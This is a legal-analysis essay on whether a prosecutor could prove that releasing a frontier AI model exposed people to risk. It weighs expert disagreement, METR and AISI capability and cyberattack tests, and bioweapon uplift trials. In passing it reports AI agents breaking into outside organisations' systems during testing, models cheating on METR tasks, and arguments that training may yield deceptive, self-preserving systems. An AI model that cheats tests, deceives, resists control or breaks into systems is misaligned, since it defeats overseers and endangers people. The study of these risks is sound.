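The existing cases favour the defence on this point. The Court of Appeal said in *EGS* that a risk may exist without anyone appreciating it, and in *Exolum* it treated the existence of a foreseeable risk as an objective question of fact. If a risk is a fact about the world, the jury must be sure of it, so *w* has to be close to 100%. *a* can be much lower, because the prosecution doesn't have to prove that the harm was likely. No court seems to have had to separate the two numbers. In the pipeline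 case, everyone knew how a failing seal gives way, and only *a* was in doubt.

The line between them is not perfectly clear. Nobody proved that the clamp in *Exolum* was about to fail, and somebody with complete knowledge of the metal might have known that it would hold. The court tolerated ignorance about that particular clamp because engineers understood how such clamps fail. Similarly, an inspector might not have to prove that a particular AI model was going to cause the harm if she could prove that models with certain abilities and safeguards can cause it.

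Her opponents would add that a possibility needs a factual basis of its own. If a jury could convict because it was unable to dismiss a qualified person's fear, any qualified person could establish a risk by asserting it, and the developer would then have to justify its precautions under section 40. English cases already guard against defendants relying on a bare theoretical possibility, so it would be odd to let the prosecution rely on one. Law Gazette's *Expert evidence* reports a 2009 appeal in which two people convicted of murder relied on a pathologist's concession that cocaine could in theory have killed the victim first. The Court of Appeal held that such scientific uncertainty did not stop a trial, because juries deal in "realistic possibilities".

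A minority expert can still persuade a jury. Jurors don't have to side with the majority of experts, and in *Cannings* some of the orthodox opinion turned out to be overconfident. But they have to accept the expert's evidence because of what she can show them. According to *Henderson v Regina*, a group of 2010 appeals about infant deaths, there is no room for "trial by expert", and expert evidence may fail to exclude an unknown cause. Law Gazette's report of the shaken-baby appeals explains that the court wanted juries to have a logical basis for preferring one expert to another. An expert's eminence provides little basis when the opposing expert is just as eminent.

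A further question is how much detail her explanation needs. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) expects American AI developers to argue that the exact chain of events behind an injury was too novel to foresee. He wants courts to ask instead about broad categories, such as misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend), malfunction or misuse. That seems sensible after an injury, when nobody doubts that the harm was possible. Before an injury, naming a category identifies what the jury should look for but does not prove that it exists.

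### Colliders, asbestos and buried waste

Courts have heard claims of unprecedented danger before. In 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued the United States Department of Energy in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole or other exotic object that would destroy the Earth. The district court dismissed the case without ruling on the physics, because the American contribution to the project was too small for the environmental statute they relied on to apply. In 2010 the court of appeals held that Wagner lacked standing, which requires a claimant to show an actual or imminent injury that the court can remedy. A speculative fear of future harm was not enough, and the American government did not control the collider.

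The German Federal Constitutional Court engaged more closely with the scientific argument that year. A German woman living in Switzerland wanted her government to use its position at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, to stop the experiments. The court refused to take up her complaint. It said that she could not rely on a general distrust of the laws of physics, and that she had to explain how the experiments could cause the harm she alleged, even when that harm was the destruction of the Earth.

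The physicists also had a strong argument that the collider was safe. Cosmic rays with more energy than the collider can produce have been hitting the Earth for billions of years. Critics replied that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the planet, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. Physicists answered that white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones, still exist. AI developers have no comparable accident-free record.

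In *Reserve Mining v EPA* (1975), a federal appeals court acted on a danger it could not call likely. A company in Minnesota was discharging about 67,000 tons of waste rock into Lake Superior every day. The waste contained fibres resembling asbestos, and some of them reached Duluth's drinking water. Breathing in asbestos was known to cause cancer, and workers exposed to it also had higher rates of digestive cancer, perhaps because they swallowed some fibres. Nobody knew whether drinking the fibres in these amounts did any harm. A study of tissue from dead residents of Duluth did not find the expected fibres.

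The court could not find that harm was more likely than not. But it did find a reasonable medical concern for public health, which was enough under a statute aimed at pollution "endangering" people. The trial judge had ordered the plant closed at once, but the court gave the company a reasonable time to move its waste on to land.

Six years later, in *Village of Wilsonville v SCA Services*, the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld an order closing a hazardous-waste landfill and requiring the operator to remove what it had buried. The site had permits, and the operator's experts defended it. But it lay above a disused coal mine, and the village's experts thought the ground could sink and let the chemicals out. They also thought some of the chemicals might react with each other. After a 104-day trial, the courts preferred the village's evidence and decided that the village didn't have to wait for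 the injury to happen.

Some differences between these cases were legal. Wagner had sued a government that did not run the collider, while Reserve Mining and SCA controlled the waste. Both successful claims were civil, so neither required proof beyond reasonable doubt. The evidence also differed. Asbestos and toxic waste had already harmed people, and the disputes were about how the danger could reach the public and to what extent. Investigators could measure fibres in water and study the ground under a landfill, and respected experts supported each side of those disputes. The collider's critics had little support among physicists, no measurements that pointed to danger, and a proposed mechanism that depended on a series of unproven assumptions.

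Misuse risk looks more like the asbestos case. Nobody doubts that a dangerous virus can kill, so the experts argue about how much the model adds and whether an attacker could use it. Loss of control is harder to place. It has far more support among specialists than the collider fears did, and researchers can test models for some of the behaviour involved. But nobody has seen that behaviour lead to mass death, and an expert would have to defend each step from one to the other.

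### What the AI experts actually dispute

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. They disagree about catastrophic AI risk, and a jury would have to find out what each one disputes, since it could hardly settle the matter by asking which of them was best qualified.

Bengio thinks the danger is real and follows from how companies build AI agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues argue that current training methods could produce systems that deceive people and try to preserve themselves. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without acting on goals of its own. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, whose first edition (2025) recorded that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider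 it likely, and others give it a modest likelihood but think its severity warrants attention.

Hinton shares his fear. In October 2025 they signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Under that proposal a developer could not proceed without scientific consensus, but in a criminal court the lack of consensus would tend to protect the developer, at least until the prosecution had proved a real risk.

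LeCun has long argued that language models don't understand the physical world well enough to plan in it, and that making them larger won't produce human-level intelligence. That is a dispute about timing and which kind of system might be dangerous. In August 2025 Hinton suggested giving AI systems something like a mother's instincts towards people. LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own proposal, which is to build systems that can only pursue the objectives people give them, within guardrails. LeCun expects the engineering to work, and Hinton is much less confident, but neither thinks a very powerful system would be safe regardless of its design.

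Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is another sceptic about timing. He argued in the *New York Times* in September 2025 that hopes of imminent superintelligence were collapsing. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a prosecutor would ask him about the newer results. She might also want to call him as her own witness, since he has argued for years that unreliable AI can do serious harm without being especially intelligent, and that governments should regulate it.

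A developer's most useful witnesses might be Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people will have time to adapt and keep control. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. In the notation above, that is doubt about *w*. A juror they persuaded could not be sure the risk was real, even if she thought it deserved a good deal of research.

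On misuse, they argue mainly about the remedy. A model often lacks the context needed to identify a malicious request, so they would put most of the defences elsewhere, such as in email filters that catch fraudulent messages. This argument would help the developer less at the first stage of a prosecution, because a risk can be real even if the model is the wrong place to stop it. It would help more at the second stage, when the developer has to prove that further precautions were not reasonably practicable.

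They have also made concessions. In November 2025 they published a list of shared views with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development escapes human control. Both groups agreed that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, remains unsolved, and that the most powerful kind of AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Since then, AI agents under test have broken into outside organisations' systems, so none of the 2025 writings cover these incidents.

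Timing is also the main weakness in Bengio and Hinton's evidence, because many of their fears concern systems more capable than today's. A charge under section 3 would concern a particular model during a particular period. If they testified that a later model might be able to escape, the jury could believe them and still acquit the London company.

Before trial, the judge could order the experts to meet and write down what they agree on, as the scientists in *Hookway* did on a single page. In a misuse case, they might well agree that the hazard exists and leave the jury to decide how much the model added to it. In a loss-of-control case, they could probably agree that nobody has solved alignment and that a sufficiently powerful system would need reliable controls. The prosecution would still have to prove that the company's model, when released, had the abilities and tendencies that made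 an escape possible.

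## Capability trends as evidence

Test scores would probably be the easiest thing to prove about the London company's model. Researchers have been testing frontier models on similar tasks for years, scores have risen quickly, and a jury can understand a chart of them. But the charge concerns danger to people, and getting from rising scores to danger requires several more inferences.

### From a score to a person at risk

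The prosecutor would want the jury to reason like this:

1. Frontier models' scores have risen steeply, and this model's scores are among the highest.
2. The model can therefore do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network.
3. A criminal using the model, or the model acting alone, could do the same outside the test.
4. By releasing the model, the company exposed people to a risk of death or injury.

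A capability trend is direct evidence only that test scores are rising. It can help show that a model is able to do something dangerous if the tests included a task of that kind. The rest of the argument needs different evidence, however steep the trend is. Whether a criminal could repeat the result depends on the company's safeguards and on what he could have done without the model. Whether the model might act alone depends on how it behaves when its operators get in its way. Anyone arguing that the risk is real would then have to show how an attack would endanger somebody's health or safety.

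### How METR measures a time horizon

The chart a jury would be most likely to see comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the American non-profit updates as it tests new models. The chart plots each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that the horizon at a 50% success rate had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

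METR gives each task to skilled people and treats the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write that curve is

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *P* is the chance of success at a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how quickly *P* falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of four hours. Then *k* is 1, and the curve gives the model a 99% chance at tasks of about ten minutes and a 20% chance at tasks of 64 hours. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours can therefore complete some longer tasks, but it can't dependably complete 16-hour ones.

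The estimates rose quickly in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally because the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason is that METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 long tasks and had to estimate the others. The next estimate, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was at least 16 hours, but METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

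Cheating makes some estimates even less certain. A model cheats when it gets the test to record a success without doing the task as intended. The estimated horizon is longer if METR counts those runs as successes than if it counts them as failures. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on that choice, and METR did not consider the figures robust. Critics could fairly object if someone quoted only the highest figure as evidence of the risk.

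The tasks also cover a narrow range. All those in the original suite involved software or research, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task. A long horizon for software is weak evidence that a model could explain why someone's virus cultures keep dying. Proving that would require uplift trials, in which researchers compare people working with and without a model.

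### The AI Security Institute's cyber tests

For cyberattacks the evidence is more direct. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures this ability by time horizons at 80% success. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which is 2.8-fold growth in a year. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and in May AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or part of a faster trend.

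AISI calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's software results. Someone arguing that the risk is real could cite this agreement, since the two organisations used different tasks. They could also cite the UK government's description of AISI's first trends report as putting "evidence, not speculation" at the heart of thinking about AI, but their audience would learn more from one of the testers.

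AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole networks. One, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps against a corporate network. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10. That version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

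The increase from three completions of The Last Ones to six is weak evidence that the later version was better, because each version made only ten attempts. If we scattered the nine completions at random over the twenty attempts, the later version would get six or more of them nearly one time in five. Its success at Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had completed, is stronger evidence. Cooling Tower also matters more to a charge under section 3, because somebody who takes control of an industrial plant can injure people.

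### Under cross-examination

The prosecution has to prove that an attack is possible, and a model that completes it even once shows that it is possible under the test conditions. The defence would probably object that a tool with a 50% success rate is not much of a weapon, but a criminal can try again. At 6 successes in 10, two independent attempts give an 84% chance that at least one will work.

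That calculation overstates the case for the risk. Real attempts are not independent, because a failed break-in may alert the target, and operators who catch an agent evading them may not give it another chance. A 50% horizon is also an average over many tasks. If the model always succeeds at half the tasks of a given length and always fails at the rest, trying again won't help. AISI's repeated runs of one attack are better evidence of whether retrying helps than a time horizon is, because the same model sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded at that attack.

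The defence has a stronger objection, which is that the test networks were small and undefended, and AISI had already given the model its initial access. A real attacker has to break in first, and someone may notice. AISI accepts that its results do not show how these abilities would translate against defended, real-world systems, and it is adding active defences to its tests. The prosecutor could reply that AI agents broke into outside organisations' real systems during testing in 2026. She would still need a witness who could say that hospitals or water companies have networks as weak as the ones the models have compromised.

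The defence can also cite performance on ordinary work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes people who share METR's chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. In November 2026, Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared such charts with figures that AI companies had published about their own research work. He found that models reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

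OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also allows a rough comparison between real work and tests at a 50% success rate. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Several months earlier, Mythos Preview had reached 50% on METR's tasks at a length of 16 hours or more. But OpenAI's figures had been only 23% and 13% in March, so someone arguing that the risk is real could cite them too, because a model can be far worse at real work than at tests and still be improving fast at both.

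How much this gap helps the defence depends on the kind of harm. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results on 20 November, using longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker where a task needed judgement. METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. Sayash Kapoor, whom the defence might call as a witness, said this did not surprise him. Developers can train a model most easily where a computer can check the answer. Breaking into a network is often like that, because the attacker soon knows whether he has got in. The results of growing a virus take longer to check, and a model would need a good deal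 of judgement to stay out of human control for months. The November results therefore weaken an allegation about loss of control more than one about cyberattacks.

A defence expert could also challenge the measurements. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. He found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are of nearly equal difficulty for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A prosecution witness who told the jury that a tenfold longer horizon meant a tenfold greater danger would misstate both the danger and what the horizon measures.

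In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler examined METR's data on how long people take to complete tasks, which leave out people who failed and rest on few attempts. The trend's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons of individual models were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would change these horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 could become anything from about five to 28 hours. The author says that AI wrote practically all the code, which opposing counsel would certainly mention, but the code is public and an expert could check it. If the analysis is right, the trend is more reliable than any single point on it, which is a problem for a prosecutor whose case is about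 a single model.

A test can also become saturated, meaning that the best models pass nearly everything in it, so it can no longer measure how good they are. AISI had only six tasks lasting eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A perfect score on six tasks makes the horizon almost impossible to calculate, but it is good evidence that the model could do those tasks. The prosecutor should therefore tell the jury what the model did and leave out the horizon if it adds nothing.

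The latest evidence suggests that progress is speeding up, although the defence could also argue that it may slow. An early 2026 forum post, also called *METR Time Horizons*, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. But METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and reported in November that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself and saw no significant bottleneck ahead.

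That report would be hard to use in court. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because it considered the material proprietary. A judge assessing the quality of an expert's data would want to see it. Naam also cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. But a prosecutor doesn't need to win this argument, because Mythos Preview would still be able to carry out the 32-step attack even if progress had stopped the day after it first did so.

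### The dates on the charge

If the company released its model in March 2026 and the charge covered the next six months, the jury would have to decide whether that model exposed people to a risk in those months. A test of the model is more direct evidence of this than a projection of what some leading model might do at a given time, which depends on the trend continuing and on this model being typical. Forecasts about 2028 are even less relevant to the charge. Projections are more useful to an inspector who wants to serve a prohibition notice, because the 1974 Act lets her stop activities that are likely to take place as well as those under way.

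Even a short projection can be badly wrong. Starting from Opus 4.5's time horizon of five hours, a doubling every seven months would give about 6.4 hours two and a half months later. METR measured about 12 for Opus 4.6, though the confidence interval was very wide and included the projected value, so the projection was perhaps less wrong than it looks. In January, Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. Such underestimates help the case that the risk is real less than one might think, because a skeptic can fairly say that a method that guessed too low could also guess too high.

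The prosecutor also needs evidence about the right version of the model. AISI's results for Mythos Preview improved when it tested a later version with the same name. If the London company updated its model in July, a test of the July version would not prove what people were using in March. She could have experts test the March version after the event, since under *EGS* a risk can exist before anybody notices it. But the experts would have to use the tools and computing budgets that people had at the time, because an old model may do much more with 2027 software than it could in March 2026.

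The trend helps the prosecutor most with foreseeability. By March 2026, METR's chart had been public for a year and AISI had published its own tests. A company releasing its most capable model could hardly claim that nobody expected the model to do things its predecessors couldn't. If the company released it without testing for dangerous abilities, the prosecutor could use the chart to argue that the company should have tested for them.

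## Uplift studies as evidence of misuse risk

The London company's simplest answer to an allegation of misuse risk is that its model provided no information that people couldn't have found online. Researchers can test that claim with an uplift study. The largest one in a real laboratory found no significant difference between people with models and people with only the internet, but both sides would have reasons to present it to the jury.

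### How an uplift study works

Researchers first choose whose abilities to measure. Many recruit novices, because a common fear is that a model could replace the training a would-be attacker lacks. They randomly assign participants to groups, so that only chance can make one group more skilled than the other at the start. The control group gets the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other group gets the internet plus one or more models.

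Without a control group, the result of an uplift study would mean very little. Suppose 60% of people with a model finish the task. If 60% would also have finished with a search engine, the model added nothing, and the company could compare it to the steps in *Porter*. If only 20% would have, the model made a large difference. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) uses the internet as the comparison for much the same reason, since it is the alternative people can reach most easily.

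Researchers can't ask anyone to make a weapon, so they set a substitute task, such as writing a plan, answering exam questions or doing laboratory work with harmless materials. They also choose an endpoint, the result that will count as success, and ideally register it before they start. Otherwise they could look through dozens of results afterwards and report the most striking one.

Researchers often express uplift as a ratio, *r*. If *n* people seriously attempt an attack in a year, and each has a small chance *b* of succeeding with existing tools, a model that multiplies that chance by *r* adds a yearly risk of roughly

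*n* × *b* × (*r* − 1)

With 20 attempts, a one in 10,000 chance of success and an *r* of 1.4, the model adds about a one in 1,250 chance of a successful attack that year. I invented these inputs for illustration. An uplift study estimates only *r*, and does so for a substitute task. A model might also lead more people to try by making the project look feasible, but researchers can't measure that effect if they pay everyone in the study to attempt the task.

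### Early studies of written plans

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports one of the earliest studies, carried out at the American research institute RAND. Teams of experts played malicious groups planning an attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well (RAND, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*, 2024). Only 15 teams took part. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published studies, lists the result as no significant uplift, with a *p*-value of 0.64. This means that if the models actually made no difference, there would still be a 64% chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed.

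Days later, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a similar study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. A forum post about the result was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, a stronger claim than OpenAI had made. Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both studies had limitations and that neither should be treated as conclusive.

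Anthropic's 2025 trial had a more visible effect on a developer's decisions. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, or 2.53 times the internet-only score. Every plan still contained critical failures.

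Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable, and that five times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic thought the result too close to rule out the need for stricter safeguards, so it adopted them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls this a precaution, taken without determining that the model required it. Presenting the decision as an admission that Opus 4 was dangerous would be an exaggeration, because Anthropic had only been unable to rule the danger out.

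Such thresholds would also be weak evidence in a developer's defence. The control group in that trial scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high, and no model could have reached the five-times threshold. If the London company testified that its model had stayed well below a similar limit, the prosecutor should ask whether any model could have exceeded it.

Planning an attack is also much easier than carrying it out. Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye that cells are unhealthy. In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory pilot with eight participants and basic procedures, and saw no uplift. The participants without a model did surprisingly well, so the pilot was weak evidence about whether models help, but it suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many experts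 believed.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study of 153 people recruited around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use models alongside the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

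Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks modelling the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using separate, harmless materials. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which supplies to choose. The group with AI access could use any leading model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including GPT-5 after its release in August. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were switched off.

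The main endpoint, registered in advance, was finishing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. Participants who dropped out counted as not finishing.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
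| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | *p* = 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | *p* = 0.025 |
| Core sequence, estimated from all five tasks | | | 1.32 | 95% interval 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five tasks | | | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

The last two rows come from a statistical model that the researchers chose after seeing how few people had finished. It combines results from all five tasks and accounts for differences in participants' skill. The intervals in those rows are credible intervals, so the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying inside them, given the model's assumptions. Under the model, the probability of some uplift on a typical task was 85.5%.

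People with models also tended to get further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The exception was the final step of assembling the DNA, where models often suggested wrong sequences or materials.

### The company's case

The company's barrister would begin with the main outcome, which the researchers chose before the study. Fewer people finished with models than without them, so on that measure the jury has no evidence that models helped. She would warn the jurors that the researchers calculated the more favourable figures afterwards.

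She would then point out that the participants had advantages an attacker might lack: a working laboratory, all the supplies they needed and models with no safety classifiers. They also didn't have to buy equipment without attracting attention or combine the separate tasks into one project. She would ask why models that made no clear difference under those conditions would make one for a man working in his garage.

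The participants' experience supports her. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants who used the models more were not significantly better at growing cells, and over the eight weeks the model group became less convinced that the models were helping.

If the prosecutor relied on the cell results, the barrister could object that the researchers tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests. Even if the models gave no help, four independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result up to 19% of the time. The cell result was significant only among participants who attended regularly, not among everyone the researchers had assigned.

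A skeptic can also challenge the estimate of 1.42, because its interval extends only to 2.62 and includes 1, which would mean no uplift. The same analysis directly estimated the uplift for the whole sequence at 1.32, so cubing 1.42 to account for the three core tasks, and concluding that models nearly triple the chance of finishing all three, would overstate the result.

### The prosecution's reply

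The comparison on the main endpoint depends on the only nine people who finished. If models made no difference, each of the nine was about equally likely to come from either group. To reach the usual 5% threshold for significance, at least eight of the nine would have had to come from the model group.

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. They planned for 18.8% to succeed with the internet and 40.4% with models, a gap wide enough to detect with 150 people. Given the success rate they saw in the internet group, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. To detect a doubling of the success rate with the 90% reliability they had planned for, they would have needed about 350 people in each group.

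The trial also used old models. It ended in August 2025, and the London company released its model in March 2026. By then developers had released several generations of more capable models, and users had become more practised with them. The researchers caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The company could fairly reply that the trial being outdated does not show what a newer one would find. No published laboratory trial of novices appears to have used a 2026 model.

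How much AI helps may also depend on the attacker's skill. Hong's participants were beginners who could not ask another person for help, and the researchers asked them not to study at home. A trained biologist would know which questions to ask and would be more likely to notice a wrong answer, but she would also need less help. The trial can't show which of these effects is larger, because no trained biologists took part.

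The most impressive number in the case for misuse risk comes from a study done on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Those with access to LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts working without AI on three of the four tests that had expert results.

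This is good evidence that models give people better answers than a search engine does, but much weaker evidence that those people could then do the laboratory work. The two trials used models of the same generation, so the difference in their results is probably due in large part to the tasks. The company's expert would say that amateurs fail at the laboratory stage. The prosecution's expert might answer that the novices in the computer study often did worse than the models working alone, which suggests that people were not yet getting all the help the models could give.

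### What a non-significant result can prove

A non-significant result is one that luck could easily have produced if there were no effect, but it doesn't show that there was no effect. If models had doubled the success rate in Hong's trial, each of the nine finishers would have had about a two-in-three chance of coming from the model group. That group would still have supplied four or fewer of the nine about one time in seven.

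The result does help the company somewhat. The chance of exactly four of the nine coming from the model group is about 25% if models make no difference, and about 10% if they double the success rate, so the actual split is 2.4 times as likely with no effect as with a doubling. A juror who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely, and considered no others, should afterwards give the doubling a probability of about 29%:

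1 / (1 + 2.4) ≈ 0.29

Nobody would normally call a 29% possibility fanciful, but a juror who thought uplift 29% likely could hardly be sure of it. The juror's doubt is about *w*, the term used earlier for the chance that the alarmed expert is right about how the harm could happen.

The prosecutor might prefer to cite the pooled analysis, which gives an 85.5% probability of some uplift. That figure depends on the assumptions of a model chosen after the trial, and it covers any uplift on a typical task, however small. Even if a juror accepted the figure, she would have about a one in seven chance of being wrong to conclude that models help novices in the laboratory, so she should not be sure of it on this evidence alone.

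Each side therefore has to avoid overstating the result. The company can't tell the jury that scientists have shown that models are harmless in this respect. If the prosecutor argues that uplift must be a real danger because the trial was too small to exclude it, she repeats the mistake from *Cannings*. She needs other evidence, such as tests of the London company's own model.

Both sides could probably accept the trial as evidence, because its methods compare well with those of most evidence in this field. Hong and colleagues registered the main endpoint and analysis plan, published their code and explained the weaknesses of their results. Critics might question the funding, since part of it came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic co-sponsored the study. Funders advised on some parts of the design, but the researchers say the funders had no authority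 over it. The results also make bias harder to allege, since the null headline result supports the industry's position and several signs of uplift support its critics.

### What developers said in 2026

Developers publish system cards, which report how they tested a model before release. A card can contain stronger claims than the public trials support. Prosecutors would read these claims closely, especially if the defendant wrote them.

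Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 described two levels of chemical and biological capability. A model with "CB-1" capabilities could help make known weapons, and one with "CB-2" capabilities could help make new ones. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said the CB-2 judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

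That sentence is useful evidence of misuse risk, since a company has little reason to invent dangers in its own product, although a sceptic could call it advertising. But "well-resourced" describes a team with money, equipment and probably scientists, while the London inspector's scenario involves one man with a biology degree. Anthropic was less definite about people like him. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the release, notes that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop such weapons.

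In September, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 also had CB-1 capabilities, which it defined as the ability to meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model still could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic thought Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gave limited uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons. These findings are specific to each model, so they don't justify telling a jury that frontier models in general provide dangerous uplift.

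These are the company's own judgments, and an expert who relied on them would have to explain the tests behind them. According to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, an unofficial set of notes, teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 did better than teams of specialists in one tabletop study. If that is right, it bears directly on the question Hong's trial left open, whether models help people who already have training. The prosecutor would still need the study itself, including the number of teams and the scoring method. Like the early trials, a tabletop study also does not test whether participants could make the plan work in a laboratory.

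The London company may never have run an uplift trial. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven major developers and listed a trial only for Anthropic. If the company has no trial data, the prosecutor can have experts test the March version afterwards, but a laboratory trial large enough to be conclusive would take hundreds of people and several months. She might have to rely on a smaller study of written answers, and the company would then use Hong's trial to argue that written answers prove little about laboratory work.

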